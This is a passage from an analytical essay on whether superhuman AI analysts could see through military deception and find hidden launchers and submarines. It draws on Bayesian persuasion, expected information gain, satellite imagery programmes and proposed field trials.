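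### The price of a consistent lie

Few states can put their whole army inside a cryptographic protocol. Most deception is a story told through many channels at once, and people who expect a great deal from superhuman analysts think this is where it will fail. A false missile base needs buildings, but also power, deliveries, radio traffic, soldiers with families, and a history that goes back before the first photograph. If the deceiver gets each channel right 95 percent of the time, independently, the chance of getting them all right is

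$$0.95^{5} \approx 77\%, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 36\%, \qquad 0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

Intelligence services staffed by humans make deception easier than it needs to be, because the people who read photographs often work in a different building from those who read intercepts. Twenty channels of intelligence form 190 pairs that could contradict each other, and a system that reads everything can check every pair.

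The deception before the Normandy landings of 1944 worked under nearly ideal conditions. British planners convinced German commanders to expect the invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, although one account quoted by Geist and Blumenthal compares the planners to students preparing a hoax. Britain controlled practically every German agent in the country, and few German reconnaissance aircraft got through, so Germany had almost no way to check the story. The Pas-de-Calais was also the shortest crossing, and German commanders already thought it the most likely landing site. A state trying this today would have to contend with commercial satellites and every phone in the area.

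In a small 2025 example of this kind of checking, Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, attached false GPS coordinates to photographs and gave them to OpenAI's model o3. The coordinates on one photograph pointed to suburban Bangkok, but the picture showed coffee country in the Andes. The model's answer, which Willison quotes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, dismissed the coordinates as spoofed or out of date.

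This lie was easy to catch because Bangkok and the Andes are on opposite sides of the world, and Patterson had reminded the model to read the coordinates. A false tag a few kilometres along the same valley would probably have gone undetected, because even the best models in Anthropic's later test had a typical error of 37 km.

The answer also mentioned an innocent explanation, a camera with stale GPS data. Analysts would face many such cases because genuine records are full of mistakes. If each pair of honest channels had a 1 percent chance of seeming to conflict, 85 percent of honest files with twenty channels would contain at least one apparent contradiction. An analyst who treated every contradiction as proof of deception would wrongly flag all of these files. To avoid this, the analyst would need to know which contradictions ordinary carelessness produces, and an AI system that had read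 millions of honest records might know that well.

### The deceiver's own AI

Geist's answer is that the side with something to hide will have AI as well. He and Blumenthal describe how engineers already build systems that learn to deceive. One program generates fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by competing with the other. If the second program sees equal numbers of real and fake items and judges perfectly, then for any item it should report

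$$\text{probability that the item is real} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

where p is how often such an item occurs among the real ones and q how often it occurs among the fakes. The ratio p/q is the likelihood ratio. The generator has won when the answer is one half for every item, so the training pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, which is the definition of a perfect decoy.

The hider also has better training data. An army can photograph both its launchers and its decoys from every angle and in all weathers. Its rival has only the pictures it managed to take, some of which may show decoys. Lin adds that the hider can test countermeasures against its own simulated attacks, while the attacker must plan without knowing how the hider will respond. Geist goes further, arguing that AI will help the hider most.

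Geist and Blumenthal use the term "fog of war machine" for an automated planner that would combine decoys, false signals and carefully placed real equipment to make the data meaningless to both people and machines. According to Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he describes an extreme form in which every sensor reading supports several contradictory conclusions, none of which can be confirmed.

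These arguments are stronger for digital deception than for physical deception. A program can produce a million false documents or posts for very little money. It can design a decoy launcher, but somebody still has to build, move, heat and guard it in view of the other side's sensors. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that deception uses resources that could otherwise go directly into fighting, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none.

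The hider's tests are also only as reliable as its estimate of the finder's abilities. Suppose the hider's best AI system can tell its decoys from its launchers with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 per photograph. Over twenty photographs taken in different conditions, the ratios would multiply to about 2.7, which raises the probability of picking the real launcher among 99 decoys from 1 percent to under 3 percent. The hider would reasonably conclude that the decoys work. If the finder's system gets a ratio of 1.5 from the same photographs, the ratios multiply to about 3,300, and the finder picks the launcher with 97 percent confidence.

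So the counter-reply works best when the two sides' AI is about equally good, but here one state has a large lead. Winter-Levy's remark that a rival might not notice a sudden improvement in analysis applies fully in this case, because the hider can't test its concealment against an analyst it doesn't know about. A cautious hider could still build in a margin of safety, or use methods that don't depend on the analyst's skill, such as putting a roof over the road.

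Geist and Blumenthal think that if AI does help deception more than detection, it might bring about a "deception-dominant" world, in which states can no longer judge whether attack or defence has the advantage and even honest attempts at openness look like possible tricks. But a state that cannot trust its picture of a rival's forces also cannot be sure of destroying them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts Geist's view with the fear that superintelligent AI would make a disarming strike possible, and concludes that military AI will not have a uniform effect on deterrence.

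### What a rational analyst still learns

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model, which they called Bayesian persuasion, of a sender who controls the evidence that a perfectly rational reader sees. The sender commits to a rule for which evidence will appear under each possible truth. The reader knows this rule and uses Bayes' rule to update on the evidence that appears. Under any such rule, the reader's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to what they were before. The sender therefore can't persuade such a reader of a falsehood on average, but can choose how much the reader learns.

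Suppose a state has 100 shelters, 60 of which hold launchers. Its rival knows how many launchers there are but not which shelters hold them, and will strike any shelter with at least a 50 percent chance of holding one. If all the shelters look the same, each has a 60 percent chance, so the rival strikes them all and destroys all 60 launchers. If the state reveals where all the launchers are, the rival destroys the same 60. But if the state leaves 21 launchers in plain view and makes the other 39 occupied shelters look the same as the 40 empty ones, each of those 79 shelters has about a 49 percent chance of holding a launcher. The rival leaves them alone, and 39 launchers survive.

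The rival has made no mistake, knows exactly what the owner did, and has located 21 launchers, but it gains almost nothing from the evidence. Its score is the number of launchers it destroys minus the number of strikes on empty shelters. Without any evidence, it would strike every shelter and score 20. It would score 21 with the evidence the owner designed and 60 with full knowledge.

The example also shows how much a rival could gain from better analysis. The scheme leaves the hidden shelters just below the threshold, so any leak would push some over it. Suppose the rival can extract a clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 from tyre marks or heat, and the owner cannot suppress it. The owner could then safely hide only 19 launchers among the 40 empty shelters, and would have to give up the other 41. If the best clue had a likelihood ratio of 10, the owner could safely hide only three.

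Real adversaries do not publish their rule or promise to keep to it. Without that commitment, a rational reader ignores any claim the owner would make whether or not it was true, such as Iraq's statements about its aluminium tubes. But a reader who is wrong about the rule can end up worse off than with no evidence. Suppose the rival did not know the number of launchers and believed the owner always left them in the open and covered only empty shelters. It would strike the 21 in the open and declare the arsenal destroyed. A superhuman ability to apply Bayes' rule would not prevent this, though it might help the rival think of more rules the owner could be following.

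### Measuring the contest

An army could measure most of the disputed quantities on a training range. It would park a few real launchers among decoys of several prices, observe them with cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and give the data to experienced analysts and to AI systems. The useful results would be the likelihood ratio of each cue and, most importantly, whether decoys that pass one test tend to pass the others. That correlation determines whether three cues together imply a 91 percent or a 9 percent chance that a launcher is real.

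The trial would then have to vary the AI gap between the two sides, with the decoy designers testing their work on a system one or two generations older than the searchers' system. If the searchers' success stayed near chance, the hider's knowledge of its own equipment would matter more than a lead in AI, as Geist expects. If their success rose steeply as the gap widened, a leading state could expect to see through deceptions that its rival had carefully tested.

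Researchers without launchers could run a version of this test with documents. They could generate fictional intelligence files, have one AI system plant lies in them under a fixed budget, and ask another to find the truth. As with simulated telemetry, in simple cases they could calculate the best possible conclusion and use it to separate lies that left no trace from lies the analyst should have caught.

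The results of either trial would go out of date quickly, which would hurt the hider more than the finder. Images of a decoy that fools this year's systems stay in the satellite archive, where next year's systems can analyze them again. That matters little for a launcher that moved the same night, but a state that faked a factory or a weapon's size would need the deception to survive every later analysis of the same images.

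## Choosing what to observe next

An analyst who can't tell a decoy from a launcher in the photographs on file may be able to order another one, taken just before dawn when a cold engine stands out. The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can learn from a fixed body of evidence E, but a new observation Y raises the limit. By the chain rule,

$$I(X;E,Y) = I(X;E) + I(X;Y|E)$$

The last term is what the observation adds for someone who already has the file. Its size depends on which observation the analyst chooses, so a superhuman analyst could learn more both by interpreting evidence better and by choosing more informative observations.

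### What an observation is worth

Nobody knows the result of an observation in advance, but an analyst can work out how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. Statisticians call this average the expected information gain, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits it to Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. If $H$ is the entropy now, $P(y)$ the probability of result y and $H_y$ the entropy that would remain after it, then

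$$\text{expected information gain} = H - \sum_y P(y)\,H_y$$

As Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out, this is the same quantity as the mutual information between the hidden fact and the result. For one launcher in 64 equally likely shelters, the gain depends on how many shelters an observation covers:

| Shelters covered by one yes-or-no observation | Expected information gain |
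|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 bits |
| 8 | 0.54 bits |
| 16 | 0.81 bits |
| 32 | 1 bit |

Halving the remaining shelters each time finds the launcher in six observations, while checking single shelters in random order takes about 32 on average.

Background knowledge changes which observation is best. For the crew that spends half its nights in the shelter nearest the barracks, looking inside that shelter gives 1 bit of information, while looking inside any other gives about 0.07 bits.

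The observation that yields the most information immediately can also be a poor first step in a sequence. If each photograph covers eight of the 64 shelters, two photographs yield about 1.1 bits about the launcher's location. The analyst could instead use the first observation to learn which van carries the relief crew. This reveals nothing about the launcher's location, but the analyst can then watch which of four roads the van takes. If the shelters are divided evenly among the roads, the two observations together yield 2 bits.

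Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as the analyst's model of how results arise. American analysts who had dismissed calutrons before the Gulf War would have seen little value in an observation that could reveal one. Counting bits can also mislead when some wrong answers do more harm than others, so the planner has to weigh each observation by how much harm a wrong answer would do. There is almost no entropy in whether a very unlikely secret programme exists, so a planner who only maximised bits would spend all year looking for launchers and never check for the programme.

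### How well AI systems ask questions

Researchers mostly test this skill with the game Twenty Questions. Language models are not naturally good at it. *GuessingGame* (2025) reports that they often ask vague or redundant questions, and that games were expected to be 43 percent shorter when the information gained per question was one standard deviation higher. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) got substantially better results by having software estimate the expected information gain of possible questions and ask the one with the highest estimate.

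*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose informative questions by rewarding it for expected information gain. The model improved on kinds of object it had not trained on, and on a test in which a model questions a patient. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a model to imitate an ideal questioner and found no such transfer to tasks left out of training. So it is unclear whether a model that learns to ask good questions in a game would ask better ones about a missile field.

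In these games the other player answers honestly and the object stays the same, but a rival may mislead the analyst or change what it is hiding. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with professional intelligence collection planners.

### Directing existing means

The United States has worked on automated collection for years. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs its spy satellites, has released papers on a research programme called Sentient. The NRO describes software that would work out what a situation means, what further information is needed and how to coordinate satellites to get it. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love our Crowded Skies*, a Cipher Brief column by a leader of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses the pictures, says the aim is to task satellites "to confirm or deny a problem-focused hypothesis". That works only if the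 rival hypotheses predict different pictures. A photograph that would show the same trucks whether a site made vaccines or weapons has an expected gain of zero on that question.

The released papers describe the designers' goals but not how well the system worked. The supply of satellites has since grown, and *Chris Scolese on AI's Role in NRO's Space-Based Intel Capability Delivery* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NRO added more than 200 in two years. FPRI expects the main gains against mobile missiles to come from frequent, unobtrusive contact by many kinds of sensors, which AI would have to aim.

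A superhuman analyst could also suggest questions to ask people. For example, an engineer who had worked inside the Soviet enrichment plants could have said whether they used centrifuges, which would have corrected much of the Western underestimate of Soviet uranium. Knowing which answers would most change the estimate would be very useful to an inspector allowed to visit only a few buildings, or to an officer with an hour to question a defector.

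An analyst can also provoke a response. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island, but they could not confirm it from the messages they had intercepted. They arranged for Midway to report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. This was more convincing than any further analysis of the earlier messages would have been.

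Provoking a nuclear force is far more dangerous. A state might learn a great deal by frightening a rival into sending out all its launchers and watching where they went, so an analyst that ranked actions only by information gained might recommend doing this. FPRI says no country has ever dispersed its entire mobile missile force, and warns that doing so could lead an enemy to strike first.

### Material nobody has read

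Some useful observations are already in the service's archives. They are still new evidence to an analyst who has never looked at them, and the adversary can no longer change them or notice that someone is reading them. After American intelligence located Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan in 2011, the NGA "went back in time" (Connecticut Public, 2020) through older pictures that showed it under construction. The pictures became useful only once somebody knew where to look, as with the Sverdlovsk roadblocks.

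CORONA, America's first spy-satellite programme, took over 800,000 pictures in twelve years, according to NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*. NGA was receiving more than a million images a day when KSJD published *A Spy Agency's Challenge* in 2020. Looking at each image for one minute would take over 2,000 people working eight hours every day.

How much of this goes unread is not public. The closest available figure is from Defense Daily, which reported that companies supplied the agencies with 50,000 commercial images a week and analysts used 10,000. This covers one supply programme, and some of the other 40,000 raw files may have shown only cloud. Robert Cardillo, then the NGA's director, said in Halldale's *Managing Big Data in Defense* that the way analysts handled video left much useful data "unexploited and undiscovered".

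People also tend to look where they have looked before. Lopez reports in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that, according to the NGA's director of analysis, analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places everybody already watches. Images of this activity usually have low expected information gain because the analyst can predict what they will show.

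Software is already reducing the backlog. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, an official said in June 2026 that an analyst's first step with a new image is to run computer vision on it. A program may therefore have checked a picture that no person has opened, though a program that looks for tanks would ignore a new power line. Breaking Defense's *‘AI gold mine’* describes the agency's plan to train AI on its archive and decades of analysts' reports on the same pictures. That should teach a model to recognize what those analysts noticed but not, by itself, things they missed.

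An intelligence service presumably examines its pictures of a rival's missile bases more thoroughly than its other material. If so, the unexamined material will hold fewer surprises about the bases than about places nobody thought to connect with them, such as suppliers, training grounds and railway sidings.

### Ten times faster, for part of the work

An analyst could also invent new instruments. In the opening scenario of OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so ten years bring a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

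Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Their most concrete mechanism is that AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical outside the laboratory. They add that no breakthrough has been confirmed. Even if one came, a large gain in sensitivity would add much less to a sensor's range, because a submarine's magnetic field fades very quickly with distance.

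Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a Lawfare article, that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. They are responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who claims that superintelligent systems could find a rival's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with drones. They remain unsure who is right.

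Their objection is that each sensor has limited range, but a state could still use more sensors. Like Winter-Levy, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) objects that cheap underwater vehicles lack range and endurance. It adds that a navy would need still more of them to keep following a submarine after finding it.

The gain therefore depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a new detection system takes 20 years, with 8 spent on theory, design and simulation and 12 on sea trials, manufacture and deployment. Tenfold faster thinking would cut the 8 years to 0.8 and the total to 12.8. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave 12. Pimpale's much shorter estimate of two to four years for a system to find submarines depends on AI speeding up engineering and manufacturing too.

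Access is a separate problem because a rival can refuse it. American scientists were able to calibrate their yield estimates at the Soviet test site in the Joint Verification Experiment because the Soviet government let them in. Better sensors would not give a foreign navy the right to put hydrophones in the waters where Russia keeps its submarines.

Pruet and colleagues conclude that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and they call for large studies. They contrast a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that the company aims to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that better predictions from flawed theories could slow science down.

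### When the rival notices

The six-question solution assumes that the launcher stays where it is. If the crew has a 20 percent chance of noticing each observation, and moves to a random shelter whenever it does, the analyst needs about 14 attempts on average to get six unnoticed observations in a row. If the crew notices half the time, the average rises to 126. Checking one shelter at a time with a method that nobody notices takes only about 32 attempts, so a less informative observation can be the better choice if it is less likely to be noticed.

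An adversary that knows what the analyst is watching can also spoil the observation. If the crew learns that someone is following its relief van, it can send four vans down four roads, and following one then gives the analyst zero bits instead of 2. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists attacks on satellites, which would reduce the number of observations an analyst can make.

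Over a longer period, a rival can change its forces. FPRI suggests that the doubling of China's nuclear forces predicted in a 2019 American forecast may reflect Beijing's fear of AI-directed searches. Goldstein and Salib expect threatened states to consider riskier steps, such as automatic launch systems. A search that located every weapon could therefore put the searcher in more danger if the rival learned of it in time to react.

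Some facts also give an analyst almost nothing to observe. Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets, which a clever enough outsider can rediscover from physics or mathematics, from social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan. They think AI might eventually approximate a private conversation by predicting the people in it. But such a prediction comes from background knowledge, and an analyst with no evidence from the meeting itself couldn't tell whether it had gone as predicted.

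Places that cannot be observed from outside may also become more important. A state that does its weapons research in a data centre leaves few of the traces that gave away earlier programmes, because it produces no test flights or fallout until it builds something. FPRI makes a similar point about the hunt for missiles, which now depends on algorithms that a satellite cannot photograph. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, when Pasechnik defected, and better-chosen satellite passes would probably not have revealed it.

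### A search of one's own forces

A large state could test directed collection on itself. During an exercise, it would hide some of its own missile units and warn half of them that someone was looking for them. It would give the same satellites, archives and budget to an AI system, to experienced planners and to a program that chose targets at random, then count how many observations each needed to locate the units. If the AI system needed far fewer observations than the planners to find unwarned units but no fewer to find warned ones, a leading state could count on that advantage only until its rival learned of the search.

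Measuring the value of unread material would be cheaper. The NGA could draw a random sample of, say, 10,000 old pictures that no analyst has opened, have its best people and its best AI system study them, and record how many would have changed an assessment at the time.

For new sensors, the most useful figure is the share of past projects' time spent thinking rather than waiting for materials, ships, factories or permission. Navies could calculate this from their own records. If the share was about 40 percent, as in the 20-year example, tenfold faster thinking would bring a new sensor into service about 1.6 times as fast. If it was 90 percent, a new sensor would enter service more than five times as fast, and the OpenAI scenario would be much more plausible.
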